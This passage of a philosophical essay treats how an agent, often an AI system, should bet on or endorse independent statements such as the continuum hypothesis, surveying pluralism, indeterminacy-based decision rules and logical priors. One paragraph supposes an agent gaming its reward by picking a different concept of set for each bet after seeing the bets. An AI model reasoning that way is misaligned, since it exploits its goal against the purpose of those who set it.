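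CH belongs to the layer above, which concerns sets of sets of whole numbers, and large cardinals no longer help there. Even so, Koellner denies that independence establishes pluralism. Some statements about whole numbers are independent in a way that gives no clue to their truth, and few people conclude that they have no truth value. Some statements in the layer below are, like CH, natural questions that forcing proved independent, and he thinks we have good reason to accept them, so these features of CH don't establish pluralism either.

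Koellner thinks a case for pluralism would need a reason to believe that no future argument could settle CH. His model is special relativity, where physicists stopped treating the simultaneity of distant events as absolute because the laws of physics provide no way to single out one standard of simultaneity. Something similar could happen in set theory. Suppose someone found axioms that settle every question about a large part of the universe of sets, at least in a logic whose consequences forcing cannot change. Koellner and Woodin proved that there would then be rival axioms that are just as complete but imply a different answer to CH. A pluralist could argue that choosing between them is only a matter of convenience.

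Koellner presents this as the best scenario he can construct for the pluralist, but he doesn't endorse it. A conjecture of Woodin's, for which Koellner saw growing evidence, would rule it out if true. In his two more limited scenarios, there are rival theories but one stands out. On his approach, mathematicians should therefore adopt pluralism only if their own results force them to. An agent that agreed with him would keep its credence in CH and keep funding research, while allowing some chance that the research will show there is no answer to find.

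Koellner's middle layer also poses a problem for Hamkins's prediction, although Koellner does not discuss Hamkins. Projective Determinacy fails in Gödel's constructible universe, which set theorists know very well, yet many of them accept the axiom. Hamkins could reply that the constructible universe lacks the larger large cardinals, whereas every universe has close neighbours where CH is true and others where it is false. But then experience of a universe where an axiom fails is not enough to discredit the axiom, and the argument depends on how easily one can move between universes where it holds and universes where it fails.

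### From many concepts to a question of what to do

In *Objectivity and Evaluation*, Clarke-Doane examines what questions would remain if pluralism about sets were true. He accepts a comparison that Gödel resisted, between CH and Euclid's parallel postulate. As pure mathematics, the postulate is true of Euclidean lines and false of hyperbolic ones, so someone who asks whether it is really true can learn only which lines they had in mind. Under pluralism, people who ask whether CH is really true could likewise learn what they mean by "set", but not which sets exist.

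Clarke-Doane's argument for pluralism begins with the claim that people could easily have adopted different axioms without running into a contradiction. He quotes Hamkins's suggestion that, if set theorists had accepted early on that larger sets have more subsets, they might now regard models where this fails as strange. If there is only one universe, it is hard to explain how we avoided believing the wrong axioms, whereas if there are many, people with different axioms would have been right about a different universe.

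He thinks pluralism in ethics leaves open the question of what to do. Suppose we ought to kill one person to save five. Someone can define a rival notion, ought*, according to which we ought* not to. Even if both claims are true, we still have to decide whether to do what we ought to do or what we ought* to do.

Clarke-Doane concludes that no fact answers this question, because it is simply the question of what to do. It isn't about which notion is the genuine "ought", since that is trivially the one we call "ought". If it is about which notion we have most reason to follow, someone can define reason* and raise the same problem again. Calling one notion metaphysically special doesn't settle whether to follow it unless "special" already means that we should, and then "special" has rivals too. Pluralism can't remove the question by allowing several answers, because we can only do one thing.

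Clarke-Doane (2024), in *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath*, applies the same idea to mathematics and logic, except arithmetic. He argues that once we set aside questions about what our words mean, the remaining question is which concepts to use for the purpose at hand. The paper answers three critics of his book *Morality and Mathematics*.

The physicist Sean Carroll thinks Clarke-Doane should have gone further. He holds that mathematics not used in science establishes only what follows from which axioms. Clarke-Doane replies that whether a theory is consistent would then depend on the axioms one assumes. Since an inconsistent theory predicts everything, whether an experiment supports a theory in physics would also depend on those axioms.

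The philosopher Paul Horwich argues that science justifies our mathematical beliefs but not our moral ones. This might give an agent a reason to trust only the set theory that science needs. Clarke-Doane answers that Horwich's argument needs a clear boundary between mathematical and physical things, and that modern physics doesn't provide one. He adds that we could easily have had different beliefs about applied mathematics too, so the problem about knowledge also applies there.

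The philosopher Sarah McGrath challenges the claim that facts never settle what to do by pointing out that facts about what will happen seem to settle what to expect. Clarke-Doane replies that even someone who accepts an argument's premises can ask whether to draw its conclusion, for instance because they doubt the rule of logic it uses. He considers settling such a question an act. McGrath also suggests that "ought" may have no rivals. Clarke-Doane responds that one could still ask whether to be guided by what one ought to do. Someone who sees a drowning child should help without first checking whether helping is good.

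McGrath's example has some force for an agent with a bet to place. If the agent wants money and knows that the bookmaker will pay everyone who bet on CH, it has little left to decide. But even if McGrath is right that facts like this one about the bookmaker can settle what to do, facts about sets don't select one concept of set if many are equally legitimate.

### Choosing the concept that suits the purpose

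Hamkins and Clarke-Doane do not discuss bets, but Clarke-Doane's remark about purposes suggests a rule for an agent whose goal mentions an independent statement S. The agent should ask why somebody set the goal, choose the concept of set that best serves that purpose, and act on whatever is true under that concept. *Reinterpreting the universe-multiverse debate in light of inter-model inconsistency in set theory* (Kuby, 2021) gives this approach some support by treating the universe and multiverse positions as strategies for dealing with set theories that contradict one another.

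Sometimes the rule removes all uncertainty. If the agent and the bookmaker agree that "set" means a member of the constructible universe, a stake of 40 on CH returns 100, because ZFC proves that CH holds there. If they agree on the universe that Cohen's forcing produces when it adds ℵ₂ real numbers, CH is false and the stake returns nothing. Agreeing only that the universe must satisfy ZFC would not help, because ZFC does not settle CH.

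The rule can also show that a question never mattered to the decision. The learning game depends on CH when the points are real numbers. But if somebody set up the game to compress data on a computer, the points are finite strings. One can number these, so Alice needs to send only one point, as she does with whole numbers. This works in every universe, so the agent doesn't need to choose between universes.

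An agent could abuse the rule by choosing its concept after it sees the bets. Suppose it stakes 40 units on CH and another 40 on the falsity of CH. If it picked a universe where CH is true for the first bet and one where CH is false for the second, it would expect to receive 200 units, although the two bets together pay only 100 under any single concept. To prevent this, the agent has to fix one concept in advance for all bets that use the same terms. It also has to consider the purpose of whoever set the goal and ignore its own interest in the reward.

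The rule gives no answer when the purpose doesn't favour any concept. This can happen with the AI system that is rewarded for each true conjecture it endorses from a list that includes Whitehead's problem. If its designers want results that other mathematicians can use, it can report which axioms imply the conjecture and which refute it. But they may have wanted the plain truth because they assumed there was only one universe. Pluralists reject that assumption, and without it the goal doesn't determine what the system should do. The system should then ask the designers what they want, if it can.

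### Weighting universes by concern

An agent could consider the results of its acts in every universe instead of choosing one universe. In a 2009 post, "What are probabilities, anyway?", Wei Dai considered the idea that all possible worlds are real and that a probability measures how much one cares about each. The post is about possible worlds in general, but a pluralist could extend the idea to universes of sets. The agent would give each kind of universe a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and choose the act with the highest weighted total value.

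Let w be the weight on universes where CH is true. If the agent's goal refers directly to sets, endorsing CH might be worth 100 units in those universes and nothing in the others, while abstaining might be worth 40 in every universe. Endorsing CH is then worth 100w, so the agent should endorse it if w is above 0.4. The calculation is the same as for a credence. As with credences, accepting both bets in the pair is better than refusing both, whatever the weights.

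The weights differ from credences in how they affect the value of research to the agent. An agent on the universe view with a credence of 0.3 should be willing to give up as many as 18 units to learn whether CH is true. A pluralist with a weight of 0.3 should give up nothing, because it already knows that CH is true in some universes and false in others. It might give up something for time to think about what it values, which is a different kind of inquiry from research into CH.

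The rule also needs outcomes that differ from one universe of sets to another. These are easy to imagine when the agent's goal is about sets, but much harder when it is about money. The bookmaker either hands over the 100 units or doesn't, and this cannot vary between universes unless set theory can affect physical events, which is disputed.

The biggest difficulty is where the weights come from. The proportion of red balls in an urn fixes a sensible credence that the next ball drawn will be red. A natural measure over universes would likewise fix a sensible credence in CH, equal to the share of the total measure assigned to universes where CH holds. Neither Hamkins nor Clarke-Doane discusses such a measure, but what they say gives good grounds for doubting that one exists.

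Counting universes doesn't give a definite fraction in which CH holds. Suppose someone travels through the multiverse by forcing, making CH true, then false, then true again, without end. CH holds in half of the universes they visit. Another traveller makes CH true, then moves to a universe with ℵ₂ real numbers, then to one with ℵ₃, and keeps repeating these three steps. CH holds in only a third of the universes this traveller visits. Both journeys are possible from any starting point, and nothing in the multiverse makes one of them the right way to count.

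Giving every possibility equal weight has a similar problem. If the possibilities are CH and its negation, each gets a weight of 1/2, but if they are that there are exactly ℵ₁, exactly ℵ₂, or more than ℵ₂ real numbers, the weight on CH falls to 1/3.

A measure is also a mathematical object, so the agent needs some universe in which to define it. Hamkins doesn't expect anyone to see the whole multiverse from inside a single universe. He also proposes that every universe, however large it seems from within, is countable from the perspective of another. The same collection can therefore have different sizes in different universes, and pluralists have no reason to treat one universe's answer as correct for the rest. Clarke-Doane adds a reason to doubt that there is a complete collection to measure. He argues that any collection of intelligible mathematical structures leaves some out, so an agent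 whose weights added up to 1 could always find more structures it had ignored.

The agent could work with a smaller collection. Victoria Gitman and Hamkins proved that a certain set of countable models satisfies all of Hamkins's proposed principles for the multiverse. The agent could define a measure on this set, but there are infinitely many such measures, and Hamkins regards such a set as only a toy version of the multiverse. In the set-generic multiverse, the agent could give all the weight to the core universe, and it would then act as if that were the only universe.

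The weights must therefore come from what the agent cares about. If it has no reason to care more about some universes than others, it can give the universes where CH holds a weight of 0.5 and endorse CH, or give them 0.3 and abstain, and neither choice is a mistake. If somebody gave it a goal for a purpose that only one universe serves, it should put all its weight on that universe. It will then act exactly as it would if it chose the concept that suits the purpose.

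## Choosing when there is no fact of the matter

One can doubt that CH has a determinate truth value without believing in many universes of sets. Field (1998) argued in *Simpson query*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, that the word "set" is indeterminate much as "bald" is vague. In his view, nothing mathematicians do with the words "set" and "member of" could rule out every unintended model of set theory, so nothing fixes how many real numbers there are.

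Field nevertheless keeps classical logic. If George is a borderline case of baldness, "George is bald" is either true or false, but it isn't determinate which. CH has the same status on this view. An agent that agrees with Field can't treat CH like tomorrow's weather, because there is no hidden fact to discover, but it still has to decide whether to stake its 40 units.

### The Cabinet

*Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (Williams 2014) lists incompleteness in mathematics among the things that philosophers have described as indeterminate, but its main example, from Peter van Inwagen, is about survival. A man called Alpha enters a machine, the Cabinet, and someone called Omega comes out. The machine disrupts Alpha's life so much that it is indeterminate whether Omega is Alpha.

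Before Alpha goes in, a broker offers him a deal. If Alpha pays about 100 dollars now, Omega will receive thousands. Alpha cares only about what happens to himself, so he would pay if he were certain of being Omega, and spend the money on a last party if he were certain of not being Omega. Williams scores the life Alpha has already had at −100, further years of life at +100, riches at +100 and a party at +10.

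| Choice | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Reject | +10 | −90 |

If the machine had a 50% chance of killing Alpha, investing would have an expected utility of 0 and rejecting −40, so he should invest. In the indeterminate case, he may already know every relevant physical fact, and there are no chances to weight the columns by.

Williams asks what Alpha would do if he faced the choice many times, with his memory wiped in between and the prize sometimes changed. Alpha might always accept or always reject, whatever the prize. He might accept only when the prize is above some threshold, as an agent with a precise credence would. Or he might be inconstant, sometimes accepting and sometimes rejecting the same offer.

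Williams builds his theory around the inconstant pattern. In his draft *Decision making under indeterminacy* (2013), he supports it with two premises. The first is that personal identity is what matters in survival, so Alpha's self-interest should extend to Omega if and only if Omega is Alpha. The second is that classical logic, with its two truth values, still holds when something is indeterminate. If Alpha always rejects, he treats Omega as a stranger and indeterminate survival as death. If he always accepts, he treats Omega as himself and indeterminate survival as ordinary survival. Williams argues that a threshold makes most sense if "Alpha is Omega" is true to some degree between 0 and 1, but intermediate degrees of truth conflict with the second premise, so only the inconstant pattern is left.

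### Caprice and Randomize

A sharpening is one admissible way of making an indeterminate word or statement precise. Alpha is Omega on some sharpenings and not on others. If "set" is indeterminate, CH is true on some sharpenings of it and false on others. An agent that knows this has a credence in CH of 1 on some sharpenings and 0 on the rest, with no single credence overall.

Williams takes his first rule, Caprice, from the philosopher Brian Weatherson. It permits an act if and only if the act has the highest expected utility on at least one sharpening. In the choice between keeping 40 units and staking them on S, staking is best where S is true, because it yields 100, and keeping is best where S is false, because staking yields nothing. Caprice therefore permits both, and would do so whether the prize were 41 units or a million.

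Caprice also permits an agent to keep its units every time, so it doesn't predict inconstancy. Williams adds a rule called Randomize, under which the agent chooses each act with a probability equal to the share of sharpenings on which that act is best. If S is true on 30% of the sharpenings, the agent should stake its units with probability 0.3, whereas an agent with an ordinary credence of 0.3 in S would never stake them.

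Choosing at random is different from deciding to flip a coin. A coin flip between keeping and staking is worth 70 units if S is true, compared with 100 for staking, and 20 if S is false, compared with 40 for keeping. Caprice forbids the flip because it is not best on any sharpening, even though choosing between the two at random with equal chances leads to the same results equally often. Williams finds this preference for making the choice oneself "both intriguing and puzzling", but he sees no argument that it is wrong.

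### How earlier choices bind later ones

Choosing at random can produce a bad series of choices. Suppose Alpha invests, and the broker then offers him half his money back if he agrees to cancel Omega's payment. Accepting would buy Alpha a mediocre party and leave him at +5 if he is Omega and −95 if he isn't. Rejecting the original deal would have left him at +10 or −90 respectively, so investing and then cancelling is worse on every sharpening. If he made each choice at random, independently and with equal chances, he would invest and then cancel a quarter of the time.

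To prevent this, Williams has the agent keep a scoreboard of the sharpenings not yet ruled out. After each act, the agent strikes off the sharpenings on which that act was not the best option. Once Alpha has invested, the only sharpenings left are those on which he is Omega, and on those he should refuse to cancel. Likewise, an agent that has staked units on CH must act from then on as if CH were true.

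The scoreboard may be only a record that constrains what the agent does without changing its beliefs. Or it may involve what Williams calls mind-making, where the agent makes up its mind, so that after staking units on CH it believes CH, although it knows that its choice was arbitrary.

The difference matters in a puzzle that the philosopher Adam Elga put to Williams. Suppose Alpha can take a few extra dollars, worth 1 unit, to make his decision five minutes later. Waiting seems obviously right, since he can then do whatever he would have done now and be slightly better off. But suppose he expects to choose at random later, with equal chances of investing and rejecting. Then waiting is worth 56 units if he is Omega, compared with 100 for investing now, and −94 if he isn't, compared with −90 for rejecting now. Waiting is not best on either sharpening, so Caprice seems to forbid it.

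On the bookkeeping reading, Alpha should evaluate complete plans, which specify what to do in every situation that might arise. The best plan on each sharpening begins with waiting, so he should wait, but he doesn't have to settle on a whole plan yet. Williams admits that this gives up the usual link between a rational choice and the agent's beliefs and desires about the options in front of it.

On the mind-making reading, Alpha assumes that he will act rationally after the delay. On the sharpening where he is Omega, acting rationally means investing, so he is certain that he will invest, and waiting is worth 101. On the sharpening where he isn't, he is certain that he will reject, and waiting is worth −89. Waiting is now best on both sharpenings, but Alpha has to be certain about a choice he knows is a matter of chance. Williams is attracted to mind-making but doesn't want his theory to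 depend on it.

### No middle course

Under ordinary uncertainty, the right act is often one that isn't best in any possible case. Williams (2011), in *Classicism and Indeterminacy*, gives the example of ten miners who are all in shaft A or all in shaft B as a flood approaches. Blocking the right shaft would save all ten, blocking the wrong one would kill all ten, and blocking neither would kill one. Someone who doesn't know which shaft the miners are in should block neither, even though in either case blocking the miners' shaft would be better.

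Williams thinks indeterminacy doesn't allow this kind of compromise. In his view, an act that is best on no sharpening is wrong. He accepts what this implies for a patient on the borderline between life and death. If doctors merely didn't know whether the patient was alive, a cheap, mediocre treatment might be a sensible hedge. But if it is indeterminate whether the patient is alive, they must choose arbitrarily between the best treatment and none.

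The consequence looks worse when the payoffs depend on a mathematical statement. Suppose an agent can have 100 units if S is true, 100 units if S is false, or 99 units for certain. With a credence of 0.5 in S, it would take the 99, since each bet has an expected value of 50. Caprice forbids the 99, because on each sharpening one of the bets pays more. The agent would have to give up 99 certain units to gamble on a question it believes has no determinate answer.

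Isaac Levi's theory of imprecise credences requires an agent's set of credences to include every mixture of its members. A set containing 0 and 1 would then also contain 0.5, and taking the 99 would be permissible. Williams rejects this requirement as ad hoc in cases of indeterminacy. Rejecting it makes sense if S is either true or false on every sharpening, since no sharpening then gives a credence of 0.5, but it leaves his agent without the 99 units.

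### Elga's two bets

Philosophers developed imprecise credences mostly to deal with thin evidence. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational agent never has them. In his example, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and you have to say how confident you are that toothpaste comes next. A range such as 10% to 80% may seem like the natural answer because you have so little evidence.

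Elga offers an agent two bets on a claim H in succession. On Bet A, the agent loses 10 dollars if H is true and wins 15 if it is false. On Bet B, it wins 15 dollars if H is true and loses 10 if it is false. The agent knows in advance that both bets are coming, cares only about money and won't change its opinion of H in between. It doesn't have to accept both, since an agent confident in H will expect to do better with Bet B alone. But he thinks refusing both would be irrational, because accepting both guarantees a gain of 5 dollars. The offer to stake 40 units on S and its twin offer are the same two bets with every sum multiplied by four.

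A single credence never justifies refusing both bets, but many rules for imprecise credences allow it. Levi accepted this because he thought forbidding it would make people's judgements of probability too rigid over time. The statistician Teddy Seidenfeld had heard that General George Marshall defined a coward as someone who would take neither side of a bet at certain odds, and he replied that cowards may be rational.

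Elga considers three ways to make the second choice depend on the first. One is for the agent's credences to narrow whenever it acts, but then someone who puts on a raincoat would have to become more confident of rain without learning anything about the weather. The others are for the agent to form a plan and stick to it, or for certain sequences of acts to be irrational. Elga objects to both with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. Accepting Bet B has the same consequences for her whether she has just refused Bet A or was never offered it, and the same is true of refusing Bet B. Elga concludes that refusing Bet B can't be irrational in one case and rational in the other.

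These objections also apply to the scoreboard. Mind-making is a kind of narrowing, and Williams replies that an agent that assumes it is rational learns from its own act which sharpenings would make that act rational. This reply is more convincing for CH than for rain, since a person who becomes confident of rain for no reason may be wrong about a determinate fact. The bookkeeping reading avoids the raincoat problem but not the problem about Sally, because under it the agent has to follow different instructions in two situations that are the same in everything it cares about.

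### Rules that don't ask the agent to pick a side

Field (2000) later proposed that credences in a sentence and its negation may sum to less than 1. An agent might have credence 0.3 in CH and 0.3 in its negation, with the remaining 0.4 reflecting its suspicion that CH is indeterminate. If it were certain that CH is indeterminate, both credences would be 0, but it would still be certain that CH is either true or false. Williams (2017), in *Indeterminate Oughts*, reaches the same zero credences from a different premise. If indeterminate statements are neither true nor false, an agent that knows CH is indeterminate should have no confidence in CH or its negation.

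This proposal is about belief, so applying it to bets requires a further assumption. A natural one is that the agent counts in full whatever an act guarantees and weights any further gain by its credence that it will receive it. If the agent has credence 0.3 in S and 0.3 in the falsity of S, a bet on either one is worth 30 units to it. Since each bet requires a stake of 40 units, the agent should refuse both, as should any agent whose credences are both below 0.4.

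Maximality is a more permissive rule for agents with a set of credences. As *Should you go with your best guess?* explains it, the agent prefers one act to another if and only if the first has higher expected utility under every probability distribution in the set. An act is permissible unless the agent prefers some alternative to it. Staking on S is better than keeping where S is true and worse where S is false, so the agent may do either. Unlike Caprice, maximality also lets an agent take 99 certain units over a bet on S or a bet on its negation, since neither bet has higher expected utility under every distribution.

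Under worst-case choice, the agent picks the act whose lowest possible expected utility is highest. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed one version of this rule, and Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed another. Staking its 40 units on S might be worth nothing, while keeping them is worth 40 whatever happens, so the agent keeps them. It refuses the twin for the same reason.

### The offer and its twin together

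An agent that receives both offers has four options.

| Choice | S is true | S is false |
|---|---|---|
| Keep 40 twice | 80 | 80 |
| Stake 40 on S, keep the other 40 | 140 | 40 |
| Stake 40 on the falsity of S, keep the other 40 | 40 | 140 |
| Stake twice | 100 | 100 |

An agent that looks only at the worst case and considers each offer on its own keeps 40 twice. On every sharpening, it ends up 20 units worse off than if it had staked twice. Under the midpoint rule, which Elga also discusses, an agent bets as if its credence were halfway between the lowest and highest in its set. The next table compares the rules. For Randomize, it assumes that S is true on half of the sharpenings. For Field's proposal, it assumes that the credences in S and its negation are both 0.3.

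| Rule | Offer on S alone | Each offer considered on its own | Both offers considered together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caprice | Keep or stake | Any combination | Stake on exactly one |
| Randomize | Stake with chance 1/2 | Refuse both with chance 1/4 | Stake on exactly one, chosen at random |
| Field's proposal | Keep | Refuse both | Stake twice |
| Maximality | Keep or stake | Any combination | Anything except refusing both |
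| Worst-case choice | Keep | Refuse both | Stake twice |
| Midpoint rule | Stake | Stake twice | Stake twice |

An agent that chooses by worst case avoids the loss if it knows that the twin is coming. Once it has staked 40 units on S, accepting the twin raises its worst outcome from 40 to 100, so it can accept the first offer knowing that it will want the second. It doesn't need a plan that binds it against its later judgement. The problem about Sally doesn't arise either, because the bet she already holds changes what the next one would do for her. But the agent can no longer judge each offer in isolation. If it accepts the first and the twin never comes, it may lose the 40 units it staked. Field's proposal, with the added assumption about guarantees, avoids the loss in the same way and carries the same risk.

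Foresight alone doesn't stop an agent that follows maximality from refusing both offers. If it has refused the offer on S, it may still refuse the twin, because 80 units for certain is neither better on every sharpening nor worse on every sharpening than a bet that leaves it with 40 or 140. To rule out refusing both, it has to evaluate whole sequences of choices, which raises Elga's question about Sally again.

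Caprice has the strangest result, because it makes Williams's agent pass up the certain 100 units from accepting both offers for an option that yields 140 or 40, with nothing to determine which. On each sharpening, the best option is to make only the winning bet and keep the other 40 units, for a total of 140, so the agent must accept exactly one offer. The scoreboard leads to the same result, since an agent that refuses to bet on S strikes off the sharpenings on which S is true and must then accept the twin.

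The midpoint rule avoids the loss, but Elga objects that it defeats the purpose of imprecise credences. If the evidence about the stranger's bag is too weak to fix a credence, it is also too weak to fix 45 dollars as the exact value of a ticket that pays 100 dollars if the next item is toothpaste. The philosopher Sarah Moss found, and Elga acknowledged, that the rule can also lead to bets that no precise credences would justify.

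Suppose, for example, that an agent can stake 40 units on each of three claims about the size of the continuum: that it is ℵ₁, that it is ℵ₂, and that it is more than ℵ₂. Each winning bet returns 100 units. If each claim is true on some sharpenings and false on others, the midpoint for each is 0.5, and the agent makes all three bets. Exactly one wins, so the agent receives 100 units when it could have kept 120. An agent with a precise credence in each claim avoids this loss because its credences sum to 1 and can't all be above 0.4. But it needs some way to choose those credences, and if CH is indeterminate, they can't be estimates of a hidden fact.

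### From persons and colours to sets

Williams doesn't apply his theory to bets on mathematics, and he warns against assuming that what holds for personal identity holds for every kind of indeterminacy. His premise about logic carries over easily, since Field accepts classical logic for CH. A philosopher who thinks that CH is neither true nor false would reject that premise.

The premise that identity matters in survival carries over only if the agent cares about mathematical truth for its own sake. The AI system that is rewarded for each true conjecture it endorses fits this condition well. If it always endorsed indeterminate conjectures, it would treat both CH and its negation as true, and if it never did, it would treat both as untrue. Classical logic rules out both outcomes, so Williams's case against the two constant patterns is, if anything, stronger here than it was for Alpha.

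An agent that wants money should instead form ordinary credences about what the bookmaker will do. The bookmaker either pays or doesn't, even though whether Alpha is Omega remains indeterminate after every physical event has taken place. This also weakens Elga's argument when the bets are about CH, because a bookmaker who decides there is no answer might return both stakes, leaving the agent with 80 units, or keep them, leaving it with nothing.

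Randomize is hard to apply to independent statements because the AI would need to know the share of sharpenings on which S is true. Williams illustrates the rule with 99 borderline patches of colour that run from nearly red to nearly orange. There are 100 places to draw the line, and if they all count equally, the patch nearest to red is red on 99 of the 100 sharpenings. Nobody has a comparable way to count the sharpenings of "set", for the same reasons that pluralists have no natural measure over universes. Theories on which statements are true to some degree have the same problem if they define the degree as a share of the sharpenings. An AI can apply Caprice, maximality and worst-case choice knowing only that S is true on some sharpenings and false on others.

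The scoreboard also imposes more commitments in mathematics. Calling a patch red commits someone to little beyond similar patches, but an agent that bets on CH must refuse to bet on Freiling's axiom of symmetry, which is equivalent to the negation of CH. If the agent hasn't discovered the proof of this equivalence, it may break its own rule without noticing. Williams makes the usual idealisation that agents are logically omniscient, which no real agent is.

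In his later paper, Williams gives advice that a real agent could follow. Suppose you have promised to bring someone a blue object, and you can bring either a blue spoon or a fork on the borderline between blue and green. Williams thinks a good agent would bring the spoon, because that is the only reliable way to keep the promise, even though bringing the fork isn't determinately wrong. By the same reasoning, an AI system that can endorse just one conjecture should choose a theorem of ZFC over CH if the reward is the same.

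## Probabilities over all the ways of completing the axioms

An agent with coherent precise credences avoids the sure losses of the midpoint rule, but it needs a way to choose those credences. Several logicians and AI researchers have tried to provide one by assigning a probability to every sentence of a mathematical language at once. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, a series of posts, describes a common way to simplify the task, which is to assume that the agent is logically omniscient and look for good probabilities only for the sentences its axioms leave open. Such an agent knows every digit of pi but can still be uncertain about CH.

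### What the laws of probability leave open

Hosni and Landes (2023), in *Logical perspectives on the foundations of probability*, state the laws of probability for sentences. Logical truths have probability 1 and contradictions have probability 0. If one sentence implies another, the second is at least as probable as the first. If two sentences can't both be true, the probability that either is true is the sum of their probabilities. An assignment of probabilities that obeys these laws is called coherent. A coherent assignment that gives every axiom of ZFC probability 1 must also give every theorem probability 1 and every refutable sentence probability 0.

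Coherence limits how the probabilities of independent sentences can relate to one another, but it doesn't determine those probabilities. For example, V = L implies CH, so CH must be at least as probable as V = L. An agent must give probability 0 to V = L being true and CH false, but it can divide its probability among the other three combinations in any way. It might assign 0.1 to both being true, 0.4 to CH being true and V = L false, and 0.5 to both being false, which gives CH a probability of 0.5. It could also assign probability 1 to both being false, which gives CH a probability of 0.

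We can do the same for every sentence of the language. We list the sentences in some order. At each step, we divide the probability of every combination of answers so far between adding the next sentence and adding its negation. Any combination that contradicts the axioms gets probability zero. The combinations form a branching tree, and each infinite path without a contradiction is a completion, a consistent extension of the axioms that decides every sentence. The probability of CH is the total probability of the completions that contain it.

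*Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Ng and colleagues, 2012) proves that every coherent assignment comes from a probability measure over completions of the axioms, and that every such measure gives a coherent assignment. The paper states the result for models, but models in which the same sentences are true count as one completion. The idea goes back to Haim Gaifman in 1964, and Dana Scott and Peter Krauss extended the theory in 1966. No probability is lost to a path that is consistent at every finite stage but inconsistent as a whole, because a proof of a contradiction uses only finitely many sentences and would therefore already appear at some finite stage.

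A measure over completions avoids the pluralist's problem of not knowing which universes of sets to include, since each completion is an infinite sequence of yes and no answers. But there are infinitely many such measures, and ZFC gives no reason to prefer one, so the probability of CH could be anything from 0 to 1. Hosni and Landes trace this point to the logician George Boole, who noted in the 1850s that insufficient information yields an interval of probabilities instead of a single value.

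### Demski's random theories

Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) proposes a way to pick one measure. A prior is a probability assignment that an agent starts with, before it takes any evidence into account. Demski's prior comes from imagining that someone writes a mathematical theory at random:

1. Draw a sentence at random, using a method that makes long sentences less likely than short ones.
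2. If the sentence is consistent with those already on the list, add it. Otherwise, discard it.
3. Repeat forever.

The probability of a sentence is the chance that it ever gets onto the list. To apply this to ZFC, one can put its axioms on the list before the first draw.

The resulting probabilities are coherent. A theorem never contradicts the list, so it has the same chance of being added at every draw and is certain to be added eventually. Either CH or its negation is also certain to be added, and whichever is added first rules out the other. If a sentence on the list implies another, the negation of the second can no longer be added, so the second eventually will be. Each infinite list is therefore a completion of the axioms, and the process defines a probability measure over completions.

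Now take a toy case. Hahn (2013), in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, restates Demski's process with a simple weight of 2 to the power of minus the sentence's length. Suppose CH is 10 symbols long and its negation is 11, because it needs a "not" in front. The chance of drawing CH is then 2⁻¹⁰ and the chance of drawing its negation is 2⁻¹¹. If no other sentence affects the question, whichever of the two comes up first wins. Draws that produce neither can be ignored, so the probability of CH is

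2⁻¹⁰ / (2⁻¹⁰ + 2⁻¹¹) = 2/3,

and the probability of its negation is 1/3.

In the full process, other sentences also affect the probability of CH. V = L implies CH, so it settles the question once it is on the list. If V = L has weight 2⁻¹², the weights in favour of CH total five units of 2⁻¹², against two for its negation, and the probability of CH rises to 5/7. Freiling's axiom of symmetry implies the negation of CH. If it has weight 2⁻¹¹, it adds two units to that side and lowers the probability of CH to 5/9. Infinitely many more sentences settle CH alone or in combination, so nobody can work out the exact probability by hand. But CH has at least a 2⁻¹⁰ chance of being drawn first, and its negation has at least a 2⁻¹¹ chance, so the probability of CH must be between 2⁻¹⁰ and 1 − 2⁻¹¹.

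A computer can't run the process exactly either, because no program can always determine whether a list is consistent. Demski gives a procedure that approximates it. To estimate the probability of CH, the program builds a random list, searches for contradictions for a fixed time after each draw, and removes the latest sentence if it finds one. It stops when CH or its negation appears and records which it was. Then it starts a new list, with more time for each search. Undetected contradictions become rarer as the time grows, so the share of lists that end with CH converges to its probability, though the program can't determine how close its current estimate is.

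### The same question in another notation

The figure of 2/3 came from the extra length that "not" adds to a sentence. A mathematician who cared more about the failure of CH might have a short name for it and express CH as its negation. The weights would then swap, although nothing about sets would be different. Hahn considers a measure of length that always treats a sentence and its negation as equally long, so that a sentence unconstrained by any axioms gets 1/2. The next table shows what happens in the toy case when an agent can bet on CH, against it, or both ways, staking 40 units on each bet for a return of 100.

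| Notation | Weight of CH | Weight of its negation | Probability of CH | Bets worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not" costs one symbol | 2⁻¹⁰ | 2⁻¹¹ | 2/3 | CH only |
| Short name for the failure of CH | 2⁻¹¹ | 2⁻¹⁰ | 1/3 | Falsity of CH only |
| Negation adds no length | 2⁻¹⁰ | 2⁻¹⁰ | 1/2 | Both |
| "Not" costs ten symbols | 2⁻¹⁰ | 2⁻²⁰ | 1024/1025 | CH only |

Neither Demski nor Hahn recommends betting on CH this way. The bets are recommended only if the agent uses these probabilities to calculate expected utility. But an agent that did so would reverse its bets because its programmer had changed an abbreviation.

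Even a seemingly fair rule, such as giving a sentence and its negation equal probability, depends on how the possibilities are divided. As with a pluralist's weights, the probability of CH would drop from 1/2 to 1/3 if equal shares went to three possible sizes of the continuum instead.

### Gaifman's condition

Demski's prior behaves oddly even on questions that almost everyone thinks have an answer. If ZFC is consistent, the denial of Con(ZFC) is consistent with it, so the denial can get onto the list and has positive probability. Suppose that probability is 1/3, and consider a program that searches for a contradiction in ZFC. For any particular number of steps, ZFC proves that the program won't have stopped by then, so the agent is certain that it won't. Yet the agent thinks the program has a 1/3 chance of stopping eventually. It would pay 20 units for insurance against losing 100 if the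 program ever stops, but nothing for the same insurance if it expired after a trillion years.

The completions responsible for this are those whose models contain a nonstandard integer that counts as the code for a contradiction. Gaifman proposed a condition that excludes them. For whole numbers, it states that the probability of a universal claim equals the limit of the probabilities of its instances taken together:

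P(every number passes) = the limit, as n grows, of P(0 passes, 1 passes, …, and n passes).

Suppose a universal checkable sentence is true. A computer can verify each instance, and PA can prove whatever such a calculation shows, so the first n instances together are a theorem and have probability 1 for every n. The limit is 1, so by the condition the universal sentence must have probability 1 too. An agent that satisfies the condition is therefore certain of every such true sentence, including Con(ZFC) if ZFC is consistent. Applying the condition again to more complex sentences makes the agent certain of every truth of arithmetic.

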